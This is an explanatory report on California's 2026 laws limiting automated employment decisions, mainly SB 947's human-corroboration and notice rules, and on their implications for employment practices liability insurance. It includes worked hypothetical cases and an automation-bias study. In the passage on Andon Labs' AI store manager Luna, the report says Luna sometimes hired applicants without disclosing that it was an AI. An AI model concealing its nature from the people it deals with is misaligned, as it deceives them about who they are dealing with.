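# California's limits on automated employment decisions and what they mean for employment practices liability insurance

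## The laws California signed and when they apply

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", which bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee solely on the output of an automated system. The same day he signed three other bills about technology at work: SB 951, on layoffs caused by artificial intelligence (AI); Assembly Bill (AB) 1883, on surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system; and AB 1331, on surveillance in workplace bathrooms. These three apply from January 1, 2027. SB 947, which matters most to employers and to the companies that insure them against claims by their staff, applies from July 1, 2027.

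An automated decision system, or ADS, is broadly software that turns data about people into a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis for a June hearing on the bill, gives examples. One product tracks office workers' computer activity and ranks them by productivity and distraction. Another scores job candidates on behavioral and personality tests and lets the employer set a cutoff. A third searches surveys and personnel data for groups of employees who might unionize. These systems make mistakes. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to grade its drivers, and the system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which led some to lose bonuses.

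### What each law does

Under SB 947's two main provisions, an employer may not rely solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer who relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision and must then tell the employee so in a written post-use notice. Section 1526.7 of the Labor Code sets the starting date. The final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site.

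SB 951 amends the Cal/WARN Act, which already requires an establishment with 75 or more employees to give 60 days' written notice before it lays off 50 or more people within 30 days, closes, or moves 100 miles or more away. Under SB 951, if a layoff results wholly or in substantial part from AI or other automation, the employer must also state in the notice how many jobs the technology is replacing, in which occupations and places, which functions it will take over, and what type of system it is (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The bill does not lengthen the notice period or limit layoffs. It requires the state's Employment Development Department to publish summaries of these notices and to report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028 on how AI is affecting hiring.

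AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, which are measurements of brain or nerve activity. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) explicitly states that cameras, location tracking and time tracking remain lawful under the act if they do neither.

AB 1331 forbids employers from monitoring employees in a workplace bathroom unless a court orders it, and in most cases lets employees leave tracking devices outside. The law is broader than the ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms described by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), a co-sponsor. The definition in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers any device that collects data on employees by means other than a person watching, with or without AI. Employers may still check the devices for a single entry and exit. They may also require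 a badge or personal alarm for identification or safety, provided it records no sound or video and contains no AI. Both surveillance laws carry civil penalties of up to $500 per violation, and both exempt some aircraft and defense work under federal law or contract.

### When each rule begins

SB 947 did not yet apply in October 2026, although a reader of the news coverage could reasonably have concluded that it did. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported on October 1 that the bill "bars employers from relying solely on automated systems", in the present tense and with no starting date. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) gave no date either. An employer who dismissed somebody in October 2026 based solely on an automated score may have broken other laws,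 but not SB 947.

SB 951, AB 1883 and AB 1331 take effect in January, and SB 947 takes effect six months later. New California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they specify otherwise, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Of the four, only SB 947 specifies a different date.

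California also regulates automated decisions through two sets of state agency rules. The Civil Rights Council's rules have applied since October 1, 2025, under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's main employment discrimination law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to larger businesses under the state's consumer privacy act.

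| Date | Rule | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| In force since October 1, 2025 | Civil Rights Council regulations under FEHA | Discrimination through automated systems, in hiring as well as on the job |
| January 1, 2027 | SB 951 | AI details in mass-layoff notices |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 1883 | AI surveillance of emotions and neural data |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
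| January 1, 2027 | Privacy agency rules | Compliance date for businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions |
| July 1, 2027 | SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal that rest on an ADS |

Old summaries are another source of error. GovBuddy's page for SB 951 has the correct text, but the description above it still lists a 90-day notice and a threshold of 25 workers, neither of which is in the law. Its summary of SB 947 includes a worker consent requirement that is not in the enacted text. Anyone planning around these laws should work from the chaptered text, the version the Secretary of State filed after signing (Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026 for SB 947).

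The rules already in force concern discrimination, which the law divides into two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group without sufficient justification. Software can easily cause disparate impact without anyone intending it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Amazon, which in 2015 gave up on an automated hiring tool after finding that it excluded women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

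SB 947 is mostly about whether a person checked the decision, rather than whether the decision was discriminatory. A dismissal can treat all protected groups equally and still violate SB 947 because nobody checked the basis for the score. An employer will also still have a discrimination problem if a manager reviews and corroborates a biased output.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 947 is a second attempt to bar employers from relying solely on an ADS for discipline and dismissal. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced the first, SB 7, in December 2024, and both houses passed it in September 2025. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) would also have required employers to notify workers in writing at least 30 days before deploying an ADS for almost any decision about them, including pay, schedules and task assignments. Employers would have had to keep a list of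 every such system in use and tell job applicants when one would be used in a hiring decision. They could not have used customer ratings as the only or primary input.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. His full message, in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), contains three objections. The first was that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", without addressing actual misuse. The second was that some of the restrictions were too broad, and he cited the one on customer ratings, which can help an employer reward good work. The third was that the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations already covered part of the problem, and he wanted to see how well they worked before adding a new statute.

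McNerney introduced a new bill, SB 947, on February 2, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). It dropped the notice before use, the notice to job applicants and the limit on customer ratings. Those changes answered the first two objections fairly directly. They could not address the third, because when Newsom signed SB 947, the compliance date for the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions was still three months off and there was no record of how the rules worked in practice. SB 947 leaves those rules in place, and a business covered by both will have to follow both.

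Though SB 947 was narrower than SB 7 in other respects, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney (2026) announced it with a ban that the final version of SB 7 did not have, on systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The ban was still in the bill in June, but by the end of August legislators had limited it to predictions aimed at workers who exercise their legal rights. They had also dropped independent contractors, whom SB 7 would have covered, so SB 947 as enacted protects only employees.

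The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14 on August 30, 2026, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 28 to 10. SB 951 passed by similar margins, 56 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate. The surveillance bills drew less opposition in their final Assembly votes, with AB 1883 passing by 56 to 8 and AB 1331 by 61 to 7. September 30 was Newsom's last day to sign or veto bills before he leaves office in January, so SB 947 will start to apply under a different governor.

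### The arguments for and against

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, sponsored SB 947. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, federation president Lorena Gonzalez argued on grounds of dignity that decisions affecting a worker's paycheck or livelihood need human oversight. McNerney's office added that employers can now choose from more than 550 "bossware" products and that such systems have mistakenly fired people.

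The Federation and its allies, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also told legislators about a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial résumé site. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions with no human input. Even if these figures are right, they don't show how many people lost a job without a human looking at the case, because the decisions included raises as well as layoffs and terminations.

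The coalition's other main example was Amazon's warehouses, where it said algorithmic speed quotas drove workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. The law that passed, SB 947, fits this example less well because it does not regulate the pace of work itself. Its review requirement applies to a missed quota only if the worker is disciplined or dismissed for it.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, as it had to SB 7. After the 2025 veto, CalChamber (2025) said business leaders were ready to work on "a thoughtful, targeted approach", but it did not think SB 947 was one. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in June 2026, the Chamber and other trade associations accepted the concern about workers losing their jobs solely because of an automated tool, but argued that the bill was not tailored to it. They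 objected that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software, that any misstep would bring costly litigation, and that it would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias. They also complained that it undid amendments opponents had won in SB 7.

CalChamber (2025) argued in June 2025 that SB 7's definition of an ADS would cover even the simplest scheduling software. SB 947 uses the same definition word for word, but fewer requirements follow from it. Under SB 947, a scheduling program that plays no part in discipline or dismissal triggers no notice or human review, though the employer still may not use it to break employment or civil rights laws. The Chamber's best-known figure, a cost of up to $1 billion, was for SB 7 with all its advance notices and does not apply to SB 947.

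### Why insurers care

The opponents who registered with the committee included two insurance trade groups, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies and the Personal Insurance Federation of California, and PRISM, a risk pool for public agencies. Their opposition may only reflect that insurers are employers themselves, but insurers that sell employment practices liability coverage also have a direct interest in how companies dismiss people.

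Employment practices liability insurance (EPLI) pays an employer's defense costs and losses from claims such as discrimination, retaliation and wrongful dismissal. The employer pays the first part of each claim, known as the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. Dismissals produce many of these claims, so a law that changes how employers must dismiss people also changes what EPLI insurers may have to pay for. SB 947's effect is probably indirect, since McNerney says it gives employees no right to sue under it. But from July 2027 an employer who relied primarily on an ADS will have to give the dismissed employee a written statement saying so, and a lawyer preparing a discrimination or retaliation claim will want to see it. If the employer skipped the human check, the dismissal becomes harder to defend, and under a typical policy the insurer pays for most of the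 defense. Coverage depends on the policy's wording, including the AI exclusions that some insurers have begun to attach.

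## Which systems and decisions the dismissal law covers

SB 947's reliance rules apply when an employer uses an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss an employee. They do not apply to hiring, promotion, pay, or schedules. Whether they cover a particular dismissal depends on whether the software is an ADS and how heavily the decision relied on it. Most of the hard cases arise because the law defines an ADS in some detail but does not say how to measure reliance.

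### Systems, employees and employers

Under section 1520 of the Labor Code, which GovBuddy reproduces in its chaptered form, a computational process is an ADS if it meets four conditions:

- It derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI.
- It issues "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
- Someone uses it to assist or replace a human's discretionary decisions.
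- It materially affects people.

"Data analytics" is probably the broadest of these terms, and the law does not define it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out that a vendor does not have to call its product AI for the law to apply.

The Government Code already uses the same definition in requiring the Department of Technology to inventory high-risk systems in state agencies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. When it is unclear whether a system meets the definition, an official compiling the inventory can list it with little consequence, but an employer has to decide whether it owes a dismissed employee a human check and a written notice.

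The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, databases and other collections of data. It also excludes identity and access management tools, which control who can log in or open a door. The exceptions for calculators and databases make more sense if they cover software that only stores information or adds it up. Nearly every ADS does arithmetic and keeps its results in a database, so a broader reading would exempt almost all of them.

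"ADS output" is broader than "simplified output". Once a system qualifies as an ADS, any information or data it generates counts as its output. For example, if a monitoring program produces both a distraction score and a minute-by-minute activity log, an employer who ignores the score but dismisses someone because of the log is still relying on ADS output.

The law defines an employee as anyone an employer employs, which leaves out job applicants and genuine independent contractors. An employer is anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even through an intermediary. Labor contractors are also employers under the law, so a staffing agency and a warehouse that directs the agency's workers could both have duties toward the same person. Small businesses are not exempt. Cities, school districts and other public bodies also count as employers, but the University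 of California counts as one only if its regents agree.

### Three uses the law bans outright

Section 1522(a) bans three uses of an ADS, and human review does not make any of them lawful.

An employer may not use an ADS to violate labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights laws, or to prevent compliance with those laws. This ban mostly repeats duties employers already have, but it adds SB 947's own penalties. Because the ban isn't limited to discipline and dismissal and doesn't mention employees, it could cover a discriminatory hiring tool, even though the reliance rules do not. Such a tool would already violate the discrimination rules for hiring.

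An employer also may not use an ADS to infer an employee's protected status under FEHA, such as religion, disability or sexual orientation. Making the inference is a violation even if the employer never acts on it, and the text has no exception for good motives. An employer would therefore take a risk by having software guess employees' race from their names to test a scoring tool for bias. This lends some support to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill would discourage tools for reducing bias.

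The last ban is on using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. On June 4 the bill had "predict or take", as the summary in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows. The change matters for union-prediction products such as the "Union Vulnerability Index", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited. The prediction alone might have been illegal under the June wording, but an employer can apparently now buy and read the index, provided no adverse action follows.

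### Sole, primary and minor reliance

An employer relies solely on an ADS when nothing else supports the decision, and section 1522(b) forbids this for discipline and dismissal. A manager who dismisses someone because of a score, without looking at anything else, has relied solely on the ADS even though a human made the decision. The enacted text focuses on the basis for the decision, while the bill as introduced put more weight on who makes it. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), another law firm's guide, read the introduced version as requiring a "natural person" to make the final decision.

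Primary reliance triggers the duties of corroboration and notice. If the output plays only a minor part, neither duty applies.

The law does not define "primarily" or direct any agency to define it, which leaves the question to the Labor Commissioner and the courts. Comparing the weight of the output with the weight of everything else the employer considered seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "relies". Asking instead whether the employer would have dismissed the person without the output would cover too many dismissals. For example, a score might prompt a manager to look into an employee whom nobody had suspected, and the manager might then find video of that employee stealing. The employer would be relying on the video, even though it would not have dismissed the employee without the score.

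### Four cases near the line

Suppose a warehouse's software sets an hourly target from past data, counts each worker's scans, and emails a written warning to anyone who misses the target three days in a row. The software is probably an ADS, since it uses data analytics to classify workers and replaces a supervisor's decision about whom to warn. The law does not define "disciplinary", but a warning that counts toward dismissal very likely qualifies. Because no human reviewed the case, the employer relied solely on the ADS and broke the law. If a supervisor reviews the worker's record and confirms each warning before it goes out, the employer relies primarily, rather than solely, on the ADS. An automated coaching tip that nobody holds against the worker is probably not discipline.

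Attendance-point systems are harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that Target, Walmart and Amazon all have points-based attendance policies. If a manager at a small employer with such a policy decides whether each absence was excused, types the points into a spreadsheet, and dismisses anyone who reaches the limit, the spreadsheet is probably not an ADS, even though the dismissal follows directly from the total. The spreadsheet is close to a calculator and a database, and the manager makes the important judgments.

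Timekeeping software that reads badge swipes, classifies each absence as excused or unexcused, assigns the points, and recommends dismissal looks much more like an ADS. The employer could argue that a strict points rule leaves no discretion for software to assist or replace, but accepting that argument would let employers escape the law by making their rules more rigid, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. If the software gives points for legally protected sick leave, the employer has a separate problem under the ban on using an ADS to violate labor law.

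A manager can also bring an ADS into a dismissal without the employer knowing. Gilman (2025), writing in Fortune, warned companies that people might use AI in unexpected ways to guide their decisions. If a manager uploads a personnel file to a chatbot and asks whether to fire the employee, the answer is a recommendation, and the chatbot is very likely an ADS for that purpose. If the manager asks only for a summary, it is less clear whether the chatbot is an ADS. A summary simplifies the file, but it is unlike the scores and classifications in the definition, and the privacy committee's analysis described ADS as typically predictive systems rather than text generators. Still, the law's definition of AI is broad enough to include chatbots, and a summary can leave out a document that would have saved the employee's job. A manager who reads only the summary may well be relying solely on an ADS,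 while reading the file as well gives the manager a much better argument that the chatbot played a minor part.

Fisher Phillips listed tools that identify layoff candidates among those the bill would probably cover. The definition of a covered tool has changed since then, but a ranking is still a form of score. It is less clear whether a layoff is a "termination decision", because the law doesn't define that term either. A permanent layoff ends someone's employment, so on a natural reading it is one, though an employer could argue that the Legislature meant only dismissals for individual conduct.

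If the law covers a layoff ranking, the company's reliance on it has to be assessed separately for each person selected. Suppose a company ranks 200 employees and plans to lay off the bottom 20. Managers spare two people whose skills they need and pick two others based on their own knowledge of the teams. The company has relied at least primarily on the ranking for the 18 who stayed on the list, and solely on it if nobody considered anything else about them. The ranking may have mattered very little for the two whom managers added.

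### The locked-out developer

One of the examples behind the bill may fall outside the law. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment relayed the case of a California software developer whose employer's system terminated him because of a data error. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation with no human involved. By the time he got the matter resolved, he had missed three weeks of work without pay.

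The software that shut him out looks like an identity and access management tool, and the bad data may have been stored in a database. The definition of an ADS excludes both. If the access tool acted on a plain record that wrongly marked him as having left, the employer could argue that it used no ADS. It could also argue that nobody decided to terminate him, since it all happened by mistake.

The developer's best reply is that the exception covers the tool that locked him out but not the system that determined he no longer worked there. That reply would succeed if the earlier system had used data analytics to classify him, for example as a security risk, but it is weaker if the cause was a clerical error. Applying the exception according to what a tool does also seems necessary to stop vendors from avoiding the law by selling employee-scoring software as a security product.

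### The San Francisco store

In August 2026, news outlets reported that an AI system had fired a human worker in San Francisco. TIME ran the story under a headline to that effect, Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* described it the same way in December. McNerney used the case to argue for his bill. "Nobody wants to be fired by a machine," he said in an article excerpted on his website, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on ‘robobosses’?*

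People had more to do with the dismissal than the headlines suggest. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a shop to run. Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but went no further until people at Andon Labs told it to look up its policy and reassess the employee. Luna then recommended "parting ways", as quoted in Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026). People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a person should handle the conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

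SB 947 was not yet law, but under its terms Luna would be an automated decision system (ADS), because it is an AI system that issued a recommendation about a person's job. Andon Labs would be the employer, since it formally employs everyone in the shop. Andon Labs did not rely solely on Luna if its staff actually checked the attendance record. It could also argue that its staff noticed the lateness and started the review, which would make Luna's advice secondary. It is safer to assume that Andon Labs relied primarily on Luna, in which case the dismissal would be lawful with proper corroboration and notice.

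The earlier warnings might have caused more legal trouble than the dismissal. If Luna issued them as formal discipline and no human checked them, Andon Labs relied solely on an ADS each time. The reliance rules would not have applied to Luna's hiring, even though it offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to 15 minutes and did not always disclose that it was an AI.

### What legislators removed

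LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) lists five rounds of Assembly amendments, from June 4 to August 21. The June 4 version was much broader than the final law.

| Subject | Version of June 4, 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | Protected alongside employees | No protection |
| Account deactivation | Same limits as discipline and dismissal | Dropped from the reliance rules |
| Predictive behavior analysis | Banned if the employer meant to use it for an employment-related decision | No general ban |
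| Individualized pay | No use of individual workers' data to set pay, unless the employer could justify it by the cost or nature of the task | No limit |
| Customer ratings | Banned as the only or primary input for employment-related decisions | No limit |

By June 16, the bill no longer included the limits on pay and customer ratings or workers' right to sue under it. It still covered contractors and deactivation, but later amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation," according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which shows successive digests of the bill. The same amendments added the July 2027 starting date. The changes to contractors and deactivation matter most to companies that find work for people through an app, where losing an account can amount to losing a job. Uber and Lyft had both registered opposition in June.

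The June version also had a long definition of "employment-related decision", which included hiring, promotion, pay and the assignment of work. The bans on predictive analysis and on relying mainly on customer ratings both used this definition. Removing those bans also removed most of the bill's coverage of decisions other than discipline and dismissal.

Without the general ban on prediction, an employer may use software to forecast who will quit or perform badly. Dismissing someone based on such a forecast will still be difficult, because an employer that relies primarily on an output must corroborate it, and it is unclear how an employer could corroborate a forecast of something the employee has not yet done. SB 947 does not require corroboration when an employer uses the forecast to deny a promotion.

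The bill shrank so much that the final law does not clearly protect the workers in three of McNerney's own examples. Besides the locked-out developer, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment relayed his accounts of nurses paid unequally by an app's algorithm and an Uber Eats driver suspended after biased facial recognition. The final law has no rule on how an algorithm sets pay, and it would help the driver only if he counted as an employee.

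The cuts left "deactivation" in one place in the enforcement provisions and "worker", which the law no longer defines, in the ban on retaliatory prediction. A contractor might try to base a claim on "worker", but every other part of the law suggests that it covers only employees.

### Union contracts and federal work

A collective bargaining agreement can exempt the workers it covers from SB 947, but only if it meets all the conditions in section 1526.5. The agreement must waive the law explicitly and in clear terms. It must also set out wages, working conditions and the other terms of work, and provide protection from "algorithmic management". The law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear how much protection a union must obtain in exchange for the waiver. The law still applies if the agreement doesn't mention SB 947, as will be the case with most contracts that predate it.

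The exemption for federal work was originally much wider. Both SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 would have let employers comply with any regulatory or contractual requirement in supplying goods or services to the federal government. McNerney said the exemption was meant for systems with national security implications, such as those that make critical employment decisions about operating aircraft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the wording covered far more than that, and he agreed to replace it with narrower language from AB 1883.

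Under section 1526.6, an employer is now exempt only to the extent that a federal statute, regulation or binding contract requires the ADS or makes its use reasonably necessary. The federal requirement must also relate to developing aircraft for the national airspace, or developing products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The replacement language refers to developing aircraft but not operating them, so an airline that scores its pilots may not get the exemption McNerney had in mind.

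The exemption also applies only to the operations that the federal requirement covers. If a defense contractor's military contract requires it to use an automated system for engineers on a missile program, the exemption might allow that use. But if the contractor ranks its commercial sales staff with the same software and dismisses the lowest scorers, SB 947 applies in full to those dismissals.

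## What the required human review involves

SB 947 requires a human check when an employer relies primarily on ADS output. If the output fails the check, the employer must drop it. If it passes, the employee gets the post-use notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used. Sections 1522 and 1524 of the Labor Code contain the whole procedure, but they don't specify how thorough the check must be.

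### Corroborating the output or dropping it

Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the employer must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use the data behind the ADS output or other relevant information. The law's examples of other information are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the reviewer doesn't have to consult any of them.

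Some guides for employers describe a stricter rule. CDF Labor Law wrote in September that a manager or HR employee "will need to review" the sources on that list. *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), from the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, told employers that the reviewer must use "information outside the system". Following either guide is good practice and will make an employer safer, but the law doesn't require these steps.

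The employer must complete the review before announcing the decision, because the notice it sends then must state that a human has corroborated the output. The reviewer does not have to be trained or independent, and could be the manager who wants to dismiss the employee. The employer does not have to keep a record of the review either, but CDF Labor Law advises documenting it, and an employer without a record will struggle to prove later that the review took place.

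The employer must drop any output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". "Incomplete" probably means that the output omits something that could have changed the decision. A literal reading could be very strict, since every score leaves something out.

An employer that drops the output can still dismiss the employee on other evidence, and it then owes no post-use notice because it no longer relies on the ADS. The rule also gives employers an incentive to keep the review cursory, because a careful reviewer may find that the output is misleading, and the employer then can't use it.

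### The notice and the data description

The employer must give the employee the post-use notice at the same time as the decision. It must be a separate document in plain language, in the language the employer normally uses with its staff, and it can go out by email, as a link or in another written form. It has to tell the employee:

- that the employer primarily relied on an ADS to make the decision;
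- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output;
- how to reach a human who can give more information about the decision and about the right to a description of the data;
- that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using rights under the law.

The employer can leave out the score, the name of the software, the reviewer's name and what the reviewer looked at. Most employers will presumably reuse one template and change only the name.

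An employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the ADS used. For a warehouse worker, this might cover items scanned, hours logged and idle minutes. The law sets no deadline for the answer, and it is unclear whether the description must include the score, since the system produced the score rather than using it as data. A ranking is even harder to explain this way, because an employee who came 190th out of 200 can learn their own figures but has no right to those of the coworkers who ranked higher.

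An employer who complies with these notice rules need not comply with substantially similar ADS notice rules in other California laws. The employer must still follow the privacy agency's rules and the rules on work quotas.

### How the independent investigation disappeared

The review was originally much more demanding. According to a legislative analysis of an early version, an employer would have needed an independent investigation even when an ADS output only assisted a decision to discipline or dismiss. By June 4, the bill required an investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the output. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the June 16 version still included the investigation, but legislators had removed it by the time they finished amending the bill on August 21.

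The wording of Senator Jerry McNerney's press releases changed too. His office promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), released when the Senate first passed the bill, and "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), released on final passage.

The June 4 version, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment summarized, also gave employees much more to work with afterwards.

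| | Version of June 4, 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's task | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data if the reviewer prefers |
| Employee's data | A copy of the latest 12 months, on one request a year | A description, with no limit on requests |
| ADS output and supporting evidence | Available on request | No right to see them |
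| Vendor, product name and any completed impact assessments | Available on request | No right to see them |

Losing the right to see the supporting evidence may matter as much as losing the investigation, because an employee with that right would have been able to tell when the reviewer had relied on no evidence.

Legislators relaxed the requirement for an independent investigation for both dismissals and warnings. There is a reasonable case for a lighter check, because independently investigating every written warning for lateness would be expensive, but legislators could have relaxed the requirement for warnings and kept it for dismissals.

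### One dismissal, reviewed two ways

Suppose a warehouse expects 90 scans an hour. Over four weeks, its software records 11,480 scans in 140 hours for a worker named Dana, calculates a rate of 82 an hour, and recommends dismissal.

If a reviewer only rereads the score, sees that 82 is less than 90, and approves the decision, the employer has probably violated even the final version of the law. The reviewer is allowed to use the data that went into the output, but the score is the output itself. If nobody looked at anything else, the employer relied solely on the output.

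The reviewer could fix this fairly easily by opening the raw scan records and redoing the division, which again gives 82. That probably counts as corroboration, because the reviewer has used data that went into the output, but it can only catch mistakes in the software's arithmetic. If the records are wrong or incomplete, the reviewer will repeat the error.

Suppose a different reviewer checks the equipment logs and finds that Dana's scanner was offline for 24 of the 140 hours. The reviewer also talks to Dana's supervisor, who remembers sending Dana to unload trucks until a replacement arrived. Over the other 116 hours, Dana averaged 99 scans an hour, well above the target. The software calculated the score correctly, but the score is misleading, so the employer has to drop it.

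If the scanner had worked throughout and the supervisor had described long unexplained absences, the same review would have given the employer a much stronger case for dismissing Dana than a score alone.

If the employer dismisses Dana after redoing the division, it will truthfully state in the notice that a human corroborated the output. The wording would be the same after a serious investigation. Dana might ask for the data description, see that hours are missing and work out what happened. But Dana will already have lost the job, and SB 947 does not require the employer to reconsider.

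### The privacy agency's stricter test

The California Privacy Protection Agency's own definition of human involvement is more demanding. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes it nearly in full. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

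SB 947 requires human review, while the privacy rules use it to determine whether their requirements for automated decisions apply. If a human is sufficiently involved, the business isn't using "automated decisionmaking technology" and doesn't have the duties that come with it. Businesses therefore have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. Inside Privacy notes that the privacy rules cover dismissals, among other decisions.

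During the rulemaking, the California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, then narrowed this to technology that "substantially replaces" them. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the change was meant to focus on riskier uses and simplify compliance. Some commenters objected that a business could now avoid the rules with a bare minimum of human involvement. They pointed to automation bias, the tendency to defer to what a machine recommends, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

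The California Privacy Protection Agency declined to add those words. It replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that analyzing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a business cannot exempt itself just by declaring that a human was involved. It also told businesses worried about the workload that a reviewer need not study "all" information. Much about the standard is still open to dispute, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per case would have trouble meeting it.

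The reviewer who redid the division in Dana's case would probably fail the privacy rules' test, because the reviewer never opened the equipment log, which was relevant to the decision. The same review could therefore count as corroboration under SB 947 but not as human involvement under the privacy rules. A business covered by both would then also owe Dana the privacy rules' protections.

The two laws give reviewers more similar authority than they appear to. SB 947 does not explicitly require that the reviewer be able to change the decision, but the employer cannot use output that the reviewer finds misleading. The reviewer still cannot block the dismissal itself.

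### Does a human check prevent wrongful dismissals?

McNerney's argument for the bill was that machines should not harm workers unjustly and that a human in the loop would prevent it. For a human check to stop a wrongful dismissal, four things have to happen:

1. The reviewer has information that can reveal the mistake.
2. The reviewer uses that information instead of deferring to the output.
3. The reviewer is able and willing to reject the output.
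4. The employer changes its decision as a result.

SB 947 does most to make the employer respond to the review, because it bars the employer from using an output the reviewer has rejected. It does much less to ensure that the reviewer has useful information, as Dana's case shows. There is experimental evidence on whether reviewers defer to the output.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people choose job candidates with help from a biased AI. The researchers recruited 575 people online and used data from 528, covering 16 jobs that ranged from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian; all four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard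 rounds in which the participant wasn't paying attention.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three they saw simulated recommendations, which were balanced in one round, moderately biased in another and completely one-sided in another. Because they had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one group. These are the results for the high-status jobs:

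| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring white candidates | Probability that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants matched its recommendations almost exactly. They resisted only when it was completely one-sided, and then only slightly. Experience in hiring made no significant difference. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor, so a reviewer's sincere belief that they are thinking independently is weak evidence of it.

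This casts doubt on whether a human check will catch a biased system, but it doesn't apply directly to dismissals. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was never clearly a mistake in any single round, and the bias showed up only across many choices. A reviewer in Dana's case, by contrast, has to determine whether the scanner was working. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a reviewer at work might know the employee personally or answer to the manager who wants the dismissal. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

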